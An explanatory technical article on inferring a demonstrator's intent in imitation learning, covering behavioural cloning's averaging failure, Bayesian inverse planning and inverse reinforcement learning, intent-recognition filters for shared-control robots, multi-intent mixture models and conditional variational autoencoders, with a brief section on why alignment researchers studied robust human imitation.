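# Inferring a demonstrator's intent in imitation learning when the intent is uncertain

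## What does it mean to infer intent from a demonstration?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually a person's. It suits tasks that people can perform but struggle to write down as rules or scores. Neural-network versions date from the late 1980s, when a driving system called ALVINN turned camera images directly into control commands. Engineers have since applied imitation learning to robot arms, video games, medical treatment and text.

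A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations, trains the policy to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that copying how an expert solves a task differs from working out why the expert acts that way. Behavioural cloning only copies, which is often enough. It can fail when people acted differently in the same situation because their intents differed, and the recording doesn't include those intents.

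### The obstacle example

In one example, people steer a small cart across a yard. There is an obstacle straight ahead and two destinations beyond it, A on the left and B on the right. Half the drivers go around the obstacle on the left and half on the right. Either side leads to either destination, so a driver who passes on the left may still be heading to B. The recording contains only the cart's position and steering angle at each moment.

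At the moment of choice, then, half the recordings show the wheel 20 degrees to the left (call it −20) and half show it 20 degrees to the right (+20). Say the obstacle blocks every angle within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Now train a policy that outputs a single number. For continuous actions such as steering, the standard loss is the squared error, as Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, set it out for robots that drive among pedestrians. A prediction *a* then costs, on average,

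½(a + 20)² + ½(a − 20)² = a² + 400.

The loss is lowest at a = 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle. The loss there is 400, compared with 800 for steering left, as half the drivers did. More demonstrations won't fix this, because they only help estimate the average more precisely. Having the model output a bell curve instead of a single number doesn't help either, because the best-fitting curve also peaks at zero. The two clusters of valid steering angles are called modes, and the average of two modes usually belongs to neither.

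*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in four navigation tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations and between 2 and 16 valid routes. A policy trained to output one path followed the invalid average on all four tasks and never succeeded. The conditions were harsh, since each policy saw only one image at the start and had to commit to the whole path. In a similar task in *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026), a regression policy that also used its recent actions sometimes got through one of the gaps but frequently got stuck near an obstacle.

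It is less clear how often real data contain such forks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression policies with generative ones (policies that can represent several modes) on 28 common robot benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Generative policies did better by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, and those tasks required precision rather than a choice between routes. Pan and colleagues also had a generative policy execute the average of 64 sampled actions, which should sharply reduce success if the samples fall into separate modes. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it either way, success fell only from 97% to 95%.

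That test examines what the policy learned, so it could in principle miss modes that the data contain and the policy lost. Datres and colleagues instead estimated the number of modes per situation directly from the data in five standard simulated benchmarks, and found averages between 1.0 and 1.23. Averaging does cause failures at forks, but the usual benchmarks have few forks, and an average can also happen to be a valid action. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data also have so few modes.

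People can produce more variety when asked. For *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), people steered a simulated robot arm past six obstacles in all 24 possible ways, with four demonstrations of each. The designers chose that even spread, so the dataset provides little evidence of how people would split among the routes on their own. Squared error is still in ordinary use. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), for example, applies it to the steering of simulated cars. Its policy also receives the lane waypoints as an input, which probably determine much of where the car is supposed to go.

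Predicting the probability of each action does not fully solve the problem. If the drivers have three buttons (left, straight, right) and the model is trained on the likelihood of the recorded choice, it learns the correct probabilities of one half, zero and one half. This is the loss Han and colleagues give for discrete actions. But a policy that samples independently from those probabilities at every step will usually switch between left and right. If the choice stays open for five steps, the chance that all five samples fall on the same side is 1 in 16. A human driver picks a side once and sticks to it, and the per-step probabilities leave out this choice that links the steps.

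### Four things called intent

Researchers call that persistent something intent, and they use the word for at least four different things.

Sometimes intent means the goal, the outcome the person is trying to bring about. In the yard, the goal is destination A or B. Jia and colleagues have a robot version in which the demonstrator picks up a carrot or a daikon, and either counts as success.

Intent can also mean the task or skill being demonstrated. *Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial on current methods, gives the example of a gripper approaching a block. The gripper is likely to be wide open if the person means to pick the block up, but unlikely to be if the person means to push it.

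Intent can also mean the preferences that lead a person to choose one option over another. A driver may pass on the left because the path is shorter or because there is a puddle on the right.

The last is style of execution, which covers the side on which the driver passes the obstacle, the speed, and how much room the driver leaves. Jia and colleagues include drivers who cross a junction safely by either slowing down or speeding up, and demonstrators who lift a mug by its rim or by its handle. Style can be hard to distinguish from preference. A driver might leave a lot of room out of habit, or out of worry about scratching the paint.

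In the obstacle example, the task is known, since everyone is driving to a destination without hitting anything. The driver's goal is still uncertain during the swerve and becomes clear on arrival. The side on which the driver will pass is uncertain only until the swerve. The driver's preference remains uncertain even when the recording is complete, because a pass on the left fits a driver who wants the short way, one who dislikes puddles and one who tossed a coin. We could distinguish these drivers using recordings made after someone moves the puddle, but not using even a thousand more recordings of the same yard.

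Knowing a driver's intent in one of these senses does not replace knowing it in another. Suppose four in five of the drivers bound for A pass on the left, and four in five of those bound for B pass on the right, so the overall split is still even. If the averaging policy knows that the destination is A, its best single prediction is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 20 = −12 degrees. That is still inside the blocked zone, so the policy hits the obstacle despite knowing the destination. If it knows the side instead, it clears the obstacle but may end up at the wrong destination. When someone reports that a model "infers intent", it is therefore useful to ask which sense they mean.

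### The inference as Bayes' rule

Write *z* for the intent, in whichever sense is at stake. It is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the model uses but the data never show. The inference is then Bayes' rule:

p(z | demonstration) ∝ p(z) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each intent after seeing what the person did. On the right, p(z) is the prior, the probability of that intent before seeing any action. The policy π(aₜ | sₜ, z) describes how likely a person with intent *z* is to take the recorded action *aₜ* in the recorded situation *sₜ*. ∏ means multiplying these values over all the steps, and ∝ means then rescaling the results across intents so that they add up to 1.

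The physics of the cart has dropped out of the calculation. Datres and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action, times the probability that each action leads to the next situation. If intent affects only the choice of actions, the starting term and the physics terms are the same for every *z*, so they cancel in the rescaling.

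In the yard, *z* is the destination, and A and B start out equally likely. The driver passes the obstacle on the left. Drivers bound for A do that with probability 0.8 and drivers bound for B with probability 0.2, so the posterior for A is 0.8. Just beyond the obstacle, the cart turns right. Suppose that, after passing on the left, drivers bound for A turn right there with probability 0.1 and drivers bound for B with probability 0.9. Multiplying the prior by both likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B. The posterior for B is now about 0.69, because the right turn is stronger evidence for B than the left pass was for A.

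The rule assumes that the intent stays the same for the whole recording, so it doesn't hold for a driver who changes their mind halfway. It also assumes that the situation *sₜ* contains everything else that affects the action, and that the starting position carries no information about the intent. If the starting position does carry such information, the prior should depend on the situation, as it can in the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a neural network that learns the hidden variable and an approximate version of this calculation together. Finally, the rule assumes that π describes people correctly. If it doesn't, the posterior can assign a high probability to the wrong intent.

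The latent variable *z* also need not match a human concept. *Robot Learning* suggests interpreting *z* as the task being performed, but adds that the space of latent values usually has much more structure than a list of tasks.

### Noise and missing data

The next action can be uncertain even when the intent is known exactly. A driver who passes on the left ten times might turn the wheel 18 degrees the first time, then 22, then 19. This variation is execution noise and belongs inside π(a | s, z).

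Lack of data is a separate problem. If only three recorded drivers ever went to B, the model's estimates of the prior π and of how such drivers steer are both poor. More demonstrations would improve both estimates, but they wouldn't show whether the driver now approaching the obstacle wants A or B. Finding that out requires watching this driver for longer, or asking.

Frequency alone can't distinguish a rare intent from a mistake. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a method for cleaning up noisy demonstrations that trains a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning, gives less weight to any recorded action to which the policy assigns low probability, retrains, and repeats. This is sensible when the improbable actions are slips of the hand. But if nine drivers in ten pass on the left, a pass on the right is also improbable, and each round of reweighting would make the policy less likely to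 pass on the right, although nothing was wrong with doing so.

### Why alignment researchers took this up

Part of the interest in imitation came from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) included "robust human imitation" among eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit.

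Taylor and colleagues saw writing down a complete and correct objective by hand as impossibly hard. If a machine learns the objective instead, it is hard to see how anyone could tell people's true goals from similar goals that diverge from them later. A partial remedy is a system that stops and consults a person whenever its training data don't settle the right action. Taylor and colleagues asked what would happen if the consultation itself became the objective. The system would then aim to "do what a trusted human would have done" if given some time to think. If a system optimised that correctly, they argued, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had held the system's capabilities.

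In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk on the same agenda, Taylor gave a plainer motive for imitation, which is that an imitator might bring a machine's cognitive advantages to a task while mostly using fairly normal strategies. Inferring a reward function from behaviour and then maximising it is less reassuring, because it assumes that demonstrators are optimising something, and Taylor and colleagues observe that people are "often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

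The condition that the human has time to think matters because recordings include what people did in haste. If a driver sneezes and clips the obstacle, the recording includes the collision, but the trusted-human target is the pass the driver would have made without the sneeze. The system therefore has to separate intent from noise to know what to imitate.

Taylor and colleagues made the problem precise by posing it as question answering. A system receives a question *x* in ordinary language and must produce an answer *y* like those a particular person would give. The system trains on a large collection of earlier questions with that person's answers. They wanted a method with a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually and robustly give good answers.

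One candidate was adversarial training, in which a second system, the judge, classifies answers as the machine's or the person's, and the machine learns to make the judge misclassify its answers. This method is only as good as the judge, so if the judge can detect bad grammar but not bad content, the machine will learn to write grammatical nonsense.

Taylor and colleagues called variational autoencoders, the family that includes the CVAE, "particularly promising", but thought it a fairly strict limitation that such a model can efficiently imitate a person only by using "reversible" algorithms. Roughly, training has to work backwards from an answer to the hidden causes that produced it, and some processes are easy in only one direction. For example, a person can multiply two large primes in a few minutes, but recovering the primes from the product alone is much harder. They asked whether adding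 suitable information could make such tasks reversible, and left the question open.

They also doubted whether imitation would scale to difficult tasks. Their examples were an engineer designing a new type of jet engine and a topologist answering mathematical questions. To imitate either, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the person, which could be much harder to learn than engineering itself. Their doubt was only about imitation, since a machine might do the topology very well by other means and still not answer as the topologist would.

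*Robot Learning* has since reported that cloned policies tend to improve with more demonstrations across tasks, robots and settings. That is encouraging for tasks people can perform in front of a camera, but it concerns performance in general. Taylor and colleagues had in mind much stricter guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

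## How is intent computed when the model of the person is written down in advance?

The calculation in the yard used probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that a driver bound for A passes on the left. Such probabilities can come from counting cases in recordings, or from assuming what each kind of driver wants and how well drivers choose, then calculating what they would probably do. Researchers call inference based on the second approach inverse planning, because it reasons from actions back to a goal. Intent here means a goal or, more generally, a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is for the person.

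A calculated model needs few or no recordings. If someone puts a second obstacle in the yard, the old counts no longer apply, but a planner can still work out the new routes to A and B.

### From a goal to action probabilities

Inverse planning begins with a list of candidate goals. For each candidate, a planner computes how good every available action would be for a person with that goal. The usual measure is Q_z(s, a), the total reward that a person with intent *z* can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing as well as possible from then on. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it in the standard form

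Q_z(s, a) = R_z(s) + γ E[V_z(s′)].

R_z(s) is the reward in the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and V_z(s′) is the highest total reward the person can expect from there. E averages over the situations the action might lead to, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose every step in the yard costs the driver 1 until the cart arrives, and later steps count in full. A driver bound for A needs five more steps if the next one goes left and seven if it goes right. Then Q_A is −5 for left and −7 for right. A perfectly rational driver would always go left. Real drivers sometimes don't, so the model makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

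π(a | s, z) ∝ exp(λ Q_z(s, a)).

This is the softmax rule, and people who follow it are called "noisily rational". The rationality coefficient λ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The driver goes left 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 0.5, 88% at λ = 1, and 99.8% at λ = 3.

Only differences in Q matter, so adding the same amount to every action's Q changes nothing. Measuring the cost in half-steps instead of steps, however, doubles every Q, so λ has to halve to describe the same driver. Values of λ from different studies are therefore not comparable. Under this rule, people also err only at random and make worse errors less often, so it does not describe someone with a systematic bias.

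### Two goals and three steps

Bayes' rule uses the action probabilities to update the probability of each candidate goal. For example, if goals A and B start at 50% each, and every step the person takes has probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, then each step doubles the odds on A. After three steps the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

If we assume a noisier person, λ is lower and the two probabilities are closer together, say 0.6 and 0.5, so each step multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

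| Steps seen | Probability of A (0.8 against 0.4) | Probability of A (0.6 against 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 59% |
| 3 | 89% | 63% |

The person's actions are the same in both columns. Under the noisier assumption, it would take 12 steps for the probability to exceed 89%. So when a system assigns an 89% probability to someone's goal, that figure depends partly on an assumption about how careful the person is.

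The model also uses these quantities to predict the person's next step. It averages the action probabilities under the different goals, weighting each goal by its posterior probability. After three steps in the first column, the probability that the next step is of the same kind is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4, or about 0.76.

### A comparison with human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether this calculation matches the inferences people make. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals, and told them that the dot was an alien that could not pass through walls. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model assumed that the dot preferred shorter paths and chose its moves by the softmax rule, and it used Bayes' rule to calculate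 the probability of each goal.

Every maze had a wall in the way, and in some mazes a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants rated A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The gap gave the dot another possible path, which the softmax rule takes into account because it compares each action with the alternatives.

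A model that let the dot change its goal midway correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96. The rule did badly only on a small group of trials in mazes with a gap, where the goal was clear from the earlier path but not from the latest move. In a later experiment, 23 people saw the dot make repeated detours through the same square and then predicted its route from a new starting point. A model that allowed an intermediate goal correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with −0.03 for the fixed-goal model.

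The fixed-goal model fitted best at λ = 0.5 and the goal-changing model at λ = 2.0, on the same ratings and with the same costs. The fixed-goal model allowed only one goal, so it could account for a detour only as noise. It therefore fitted best with a lower λ, meaning more erratic movement by the dot. A low fitted λ can mean that the person was careless or that they had an aim the modeller left out.

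All these correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match people's guesses. The experimenters drew the dot's paths themselves, so the dot had no real goal to check either against.

### From a list of goals to every possible reward function

A goal is a simple kind of reward function that gives a reward in only one place. People often care about several things at once, such as arriving soon, avoiding puddles and protecting the paint. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate the whole reward function from behaviour.

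More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the expert keeps going back to take an action that leads at random to one of three places. A high reward at any of the three would explain this. They therefore compute a probability for every reward function instead of choosing one. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward (and not, say, exploring) and follows the same policy throughout. For each reward function, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the softmax rule gives the recorded actions.

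The modeller uses the prior to add outside knowledge. If most places probably don't matter, a prior that concentrates rewards near zero suits the problem. If the task is to reach a destination, a better prior favours rewards at either the low or the high extreme.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a program can't go through them one by one. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them instead:

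1. Start from a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward of one situation.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a little work because the change was small.
4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
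5. Repeat from the second step. In the long run the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

In their formula for that posterior, Ramachandran and Amir mistakenly treat the normalizing sum as a constant. Dividing exp(λQ) by its sum over the available actions gives the action probabilities, and this sum depends on the reward function. As a result, adding 1 to the reward everywhere makes a reward function more probable in their formula, although it doesn't change what the expert would do. Dividing by the correct sum for each candidate reward function fixes this but requires some extra computation.

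They also prove that if a learner has to commit to one policy, the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the one that is best for the average reward function. Averaging reward functions avoids the problem in the obstacle example, where averaging steering angles led straight into the obstacle. Hitting the obstacle is bad under every plausible reward function, so it is bad under the average one too, and a planner using that average will steer around it.

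In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, the method recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function. The experts were two programs, one that had stopped learning slightly short of the optimum and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both were designed to maximise the kind of reward function the method infers, which makes their intent easier to infer than a person's.

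### Updating while the person is still acting

A robot that helps someone needs the probabilities during the action. Bayes' rule allows this because the posterior after one step can serve as the prior for the next. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built a filter of this kind for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot knows which objects are on the table and has to work out which one the person is reaching for, and people sometimes change their minds. The update is

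b_t(g) ∝ P(o_t | g) Σ_g′ P(g | g′) b_{t−1}(g′).

Here b_t(g) is the probability of goal *g* at time *t*, and o_t is the latest observation. P(g | g′) is the chance that someone who was pursuing g′ a moment ago is now pursuing *g*. Jain and Argall set the total chance of a change of goal at 0.1 per update.

In the two-goal example, that allowance changes the sequence 67%, 80%, 89% to 67%, 78%, 84%. The probability of A never rises above about 90%, however long the person keeps heading for A, so the filter recovers quickly if the person changes goal. Suppose the person turns round after 20 steps and starts taking steps that favour B by two to one. The filter's probability for A drops below 50% after two such steps, while the fixed-goal calculation needs 20 to get back to even odds.

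The observations are the hand's distance from each object and the person's joystick commands. For the commands, Jain and Argall use the softmax rule with λ = 0.045, a value they fitted to data from a pilot experiment. They define the filter's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot gives no help when this gap is below 30 percentage points. Above that, its share of control grows with the gap, up to 70%.

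With that threshold, the choice of λ determines when the robot steps in. In the table above, the robot helps the more careful person after one step, when the gap is 33 points. It does not help the noisier person even after three steps, because the gap is only 27 points.

Twelve novices first watched the arm replay 30 recorded runs and named the object it was heading for. The filter was correct and confident more of the time than the participants were, partly because they more often said they were unsure. The participants then drove the arm themselves. When they changed goals midway, the filter had significantly lower log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, than a method that weighed the whole path and assumed a single goal. When they kept to one goal, the whole-path method was correct slightly more often, though not significantly.

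Participants finished the tasks faster with the robot's help, and faster still when the filter used both kinds of observation instead of distance alone. However, they drove unaided first, then with the distance-only filter, then with the full one, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The filter can count the same evidence many times. It multiplies in the distance at every update, so a hand resting beside a cup keeps raising the probability of the cup even though the person has done nothing new. Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-Blimp*, study a small robotic airship that people direct by pushing it and speaking to it. They avoid the repeated counting by giving each push a fixed total weight, however many position readings it produces.

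Their version of intent includes the goal, one of eight in the main experiment, and the shape of the path to it. Path shapes vary continuously, so the program keeps many sampled guesses, called particles, each with one goal and one path shape. After a push or a command such as "go left", it gives more weight to the particles that fit it and redraws the set in proportion to the weights. For a push, the weight is the exponential of a constant times how well its direction matches the particle, so the constant plays the role of λ.

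In 300 trials, five people tried to send the airship to a randomly chosen goal. When they could both push and speak, the airship reached the goal within five interactions in 86% of trials, most often after two. With voice alone, it failed in 37 of 100 trials. Participants typically pushed to give a rough direction, then spoke to specify which of the neighbouring goals they meant.

Koley and colleagues also tested the prior in simulation. When 40% of the particles started on the farthest wrong goal, the program needed an average of 1.88 interactions to settle on the right one, compared with 1.75 when the particles started evenly spread and 1.45 when 40% started on the right goal. They take this as robustness to a bad prior. It also means that they weight the evidence heavily, so a single misleading push could hurt the estimate as much as a good one helps it. To guard against that, they keep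 a minimum number of particles on every goal, since the program could never return to a goal with no particles left.

### Several demonstrators with different rewards

So far the candidates have described one person. A dataset from many people may reflect several reward functions, without labels showing which one produced each demonstration. Fitting one reward function to the whole dataset would mix these people's aims. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How also point out that a single function has to be very complex to explain all the data, whereas much simpler functions can explain smaller groups of it.

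The usual solution is a mixture model. If the number of intents K is known, the program starts with K rough reward functions and alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that each demonstration came from each reward function, using the softmax rule or a similar one. Then it refits each reward function, weighting each demonstration by that probability. The grouping of demonstrations and the reward functions improve together, although a bad starting guess can leave both wrong.

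The number of intents, K, is usually unknown. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it with a Chinese restaurant process, a prior under which each demonstration either joins an existing intent or starts a new one. The prior probability of joining an existing intent is proportional to the number of demonstrations already assigned to it, and the prior probability of starting a new one is proportional to a constant α. For example, if α = 1 and nine demonstrations have been assigned, six to intent A and three to intent B, the tenth has a prior probability of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for a new intent. The program multiplies each of these by the probability of the demonstration under that intent's reward function, samples an assignment, and removes any intent left with no demonstrations.

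In simulated grid worlds with between one and six true reward functions, this method did better overall than fixing K at 2 or 5. Guessing too few or too many intents made imitation worse. The number of intents the method infers still depends partly on α, which the modeller has to choose. Imitation was best with α between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced fewer intents and larger values produced more, and both made imitation worse.

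Methods that infer K by full Bayesian inference take a lot of computation when situations and actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) therefore first groups demonstrations by how similar the movements are, then learns a reward function for each group. Two people who make the same movements for different reasons will thus end up in the same group.

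The intent can also change within a demonstration. Jain and Argall's constant 10% chance of switching only crudely describes someone who gives up after the fifth failed attempt. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the constant with a small neural network that takes the history as input and outputs a probability for each intent at each step. Multiplying this probability by the softmax probability of the action gives the posterior. In a simulated grid where the walker became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, the posterior followed the hidden count of hits and switched sharply after several of them.

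They also applied the method to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With three intents, the recovered rewards corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. The log-likelihood on held-out recordings was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that also used history (closer to zero is better). But the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step, so some of that score may come from choosing the intent using the same action it is then used to predict.

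Sheng and colleagues chose the number of intents partly by judgement. The held-out score rose as they added intents and levelled off from four, but they used three because the maze had two obvious purposes, exploration was a natural third, and the earlier method had also used three.

### The cost of planning and the missing goal

Each candidate requires solving a separate planning problem. This takes little computation in a maze with 127 locations, but the number of situations grows quickly once the model includes history. Sheng and colleagues note that keeping two steps of history turns 127 locations into 16,129 situations. PolicyWalk reduces the computation by repairing old plans, but it still has to keep checking them.

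The robot systems avoid full planning. Jain and Argall replace Q with the angle between the person's command and the command an automatic controller would give for that goal. Koley and colleagues use a simple equation that describes smooth motion towards a goal and ignores obstacles. These shortcuts make live inference practical, but they leave out things the person knows. In one of Koley and colleagues' demonstrations, an obstacle blocked the direct route to goal 2, so the user pushed the airship towards goal 1. The program then rated goal 1 most likely, and the user had to say "go right" to correct it.

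A more serious problem is that the true goal may be missing from the list. Suppose the person in the two-goal example is heading for a third place, C, and has four possible moves at each step. Each move the person makes has probability 0.2 under A and 0.05 under B. After three steps, the odds on A are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Yet choosing at random would give each move a probability of 0.25, so A predicts the person's behaviour worse than chance. The posterior doesn't reveal this poor fit because it always adds up to 100% across the listed goals.

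One safeguard is to add a "none of these" candidate that assigns equal probability to every move. In this example, its probability relative to A's would grow by a factor of 1.25 at each step, so with the same prior as A, it would be ahead from the first move. It would not identify C, but it would give the system a reason to stop and ask. Bighashdel and colleagues' method goes further because it can start a new intent and learn a reward function for demonstrations that fit no existing one. It would need recordings of people going to C, and someone would still have to work out what the new reward function means.

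## How does a conditional variational autoencoder represent uncertainty over intents?

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns a set of hidden codes from recorded demonstrations, along with what people tend to do under each code. Unlike inverse planning, it doesn't need a list of candidate goals or a planner, but it needs many more demonstrations, and its codes have no labels. In this section, intent means whatever the code *z* captures, which is sometimes a goal and sometimes a route or a style.

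### The three parts

The decoder π(a | z, s) is the policy. It takes a situation *s* and a code *z* and assigns a probability to each *a*, which can be a single action, a short sequence of actions or everything the person did. The prior p(z | s) takes only the situation and assigns a probability to each code. The encoder q(z | a, s) assigns a probability to each code using both the situation and the recorded actions.

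In the yard example, let *z* be the destination. The decoder learns the probability of a left pass for each destination (0.8 for A, 0.2 for B), and the prior learns that A and B are equally likely. Given a left pass, a well-trained encoder then assigns A a probability of 0.8, the same value Bayes' rule gave.

With two destinations, the calculation takes one line and nobody needs an encoder. But *z* is often a list of continuous numbers. Bayes' rule then requires the total probability of the actions across all possible codes,

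p(a | s) = ∫ p(z | s) π(a | z, s) dz,

and this integral generally has no formula when the decoder is a neural network. A program could search for likely codes separately for each demonstration, much as PolicyWalk searches for reward functions, but that is slow on a large dataset. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, instead trained a network to output an approximate posterior directly, so that each new data point takes a single pass. Their variational autoencoder (VAE) generated data from *z* alone. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, added the input *s*, which made it conditional.

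### Deriving the training objective

Training should make the recorded actions probable, which means raising log p(a | s). Bayes' rule, rearranged and put in logarithms, gives

log p(a | s) = log π(a | z, s) + log p(z | s) − log p(z | a, s).

This is true for every *z*, so it is also true on average over codes drawn from the encoder. Write that average as E_q. Adding and subtracting log q(z | a, s) and grouping the terms gives

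log p(a | s) = E_q[log π(a | z, s)] − KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s)) + KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | a, s)).

KL(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence, the average of log(q/p) over codes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The last term contains the exact posterior, which we can't calculate. But that term is never negative, so if we drop it, the right-hand side is at most log p(a | s). The remaining expression is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for p(a | s)). Sohn and colleagues give essentially the same derivation.

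For a driver who passes on the left, the true value is log 0.5 = −0.693. The table shows the bound for three possible encoders.

| Encoder's probability for A | E_q[log π] | KL from the prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.193 | −0.693 |
| 100% | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.916 |

The bound reaches the true value only when the encoder outputs the exact posterior. It falls well below that value if the encoder ignores the left pass or treats it as proof of A. Raising the bound therefore trains the encoder to approximate Bayes' rule and the decoder to predict the actions.

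In practice, researchers minimise the negative of the bound, with a weight β on the KL term:

loss = −E_q[log π(a | z, s)] + β KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder outputs a bell curve of fixed width, this term is the squared error, apart from scaling and a constant. The earlier policy trained with squared error averaged the demonstrations and steered straight into the obstacle, but this decoder also receives *z*. If *z* indicates which side of the obstacle to pass, the best prediction is −20 degrees for one value of *z* and +20 degrees for the other.

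The KL term penalizes the encoder for putting information about the actions into *z*. At β = 1, the loss equals the negative bound. A larger β leaves less information in *z*, and a large enough β can remove some of the intents from *z* altogether.

### Gaussian codes and the sampling problem

For continuous codes, the usual encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in *z*. If the prior is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the KL term has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling give:

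KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The sum runs over the numbers in *z*. If the prior is a network with its own mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, each number instead contributes log(σₚ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₚ)²)/(2σₚ²) − ½. Under the standard normal prior, a number contributes zero if the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, because it then carries no information. If the encoder outputs μ = −1 and σ = 0.25, the number contributes about 1.42 nats.

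The reconstruction error still requires drawing a random *z*. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and a random draw blocks the gradient between the decoder and the encoder. Kingma and Welling note that the usual way around this gave estimates too noisy to be practical. Their alternative, the reparameterisation trick, writes the draw as

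z = μ + σε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on any weights. If μ = −1, σ = 0.25 and ε happens to be 0.6, then *z* is −0.85. Raising μ by a small amount raises *z* by the same amount, and raising σ raises *z* by 0.6 times as much, so the gradient can pass through to the encoder.

One step of training then goes as follows:

1. The encoder takes a recorded situation and the recorded actions, and outputs μ and σ.
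2. The program draws ε and calculates *z*.
3. The decoder predicts the actions from *z* and the situation.
4. The program adds the reconstruction error to β times the KL term.
5. The gradient of this total updates the encoder and decoder together, and the prior too if it is a network.

Kingma and Welling found one draw of *z* per data point enough when each step used a batch of 100 data points.

### Reading a past intent and proposing a new one

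After training, the encoder can estimate the intent behind a complete demonstration. If only the situation is known, the prior supplies codes for intents that a person might plausibly have there, and the decoder turns each code into behaviour. A robot acting on its own normally needs the prior, because the encoder requires actions that the robot has not yet chosen.

However, training relies mostly on the encoder. Sohn and colleagues point out that reconstructing an answer is easier than predicting it, because the encoder's input already contains the answer. They tried increasing the weight on the KL term to bring the encoder and prior closer together, but this didn't help. They also tried removing the encoder and drawing *z* from the prior during training.

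Their test on handwritten digits shows why the encoder matters. The models received one quarter of an image and had to fill in the rest, which is ambiguous because the same corner can belong to a 4 or a 9. The score was the negative log-likelihood of the true image, where lower is better. An ordinary network scored 99.75, the model trained without an encoder scored 99.82, and the CVAE scored 63.91. With three quarters of the image given, *z* had less ambiguity to capture, and the gap narrowed, with the CVAE scoring 20.95 and the ordinary network 25.99.

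Training with no encoder draws *z* regardless of what the driver did. In the yard, a value of *z* that might have come to mean "left" is then paired with a right pass half the time, so the decoder does best to ignore *z* and predict the average. But for outlining birds in photographs, the version without an encoder was the most accurate of those Sohn and colleagues proposed. That task rewards one good answer more than a range of possible ones.

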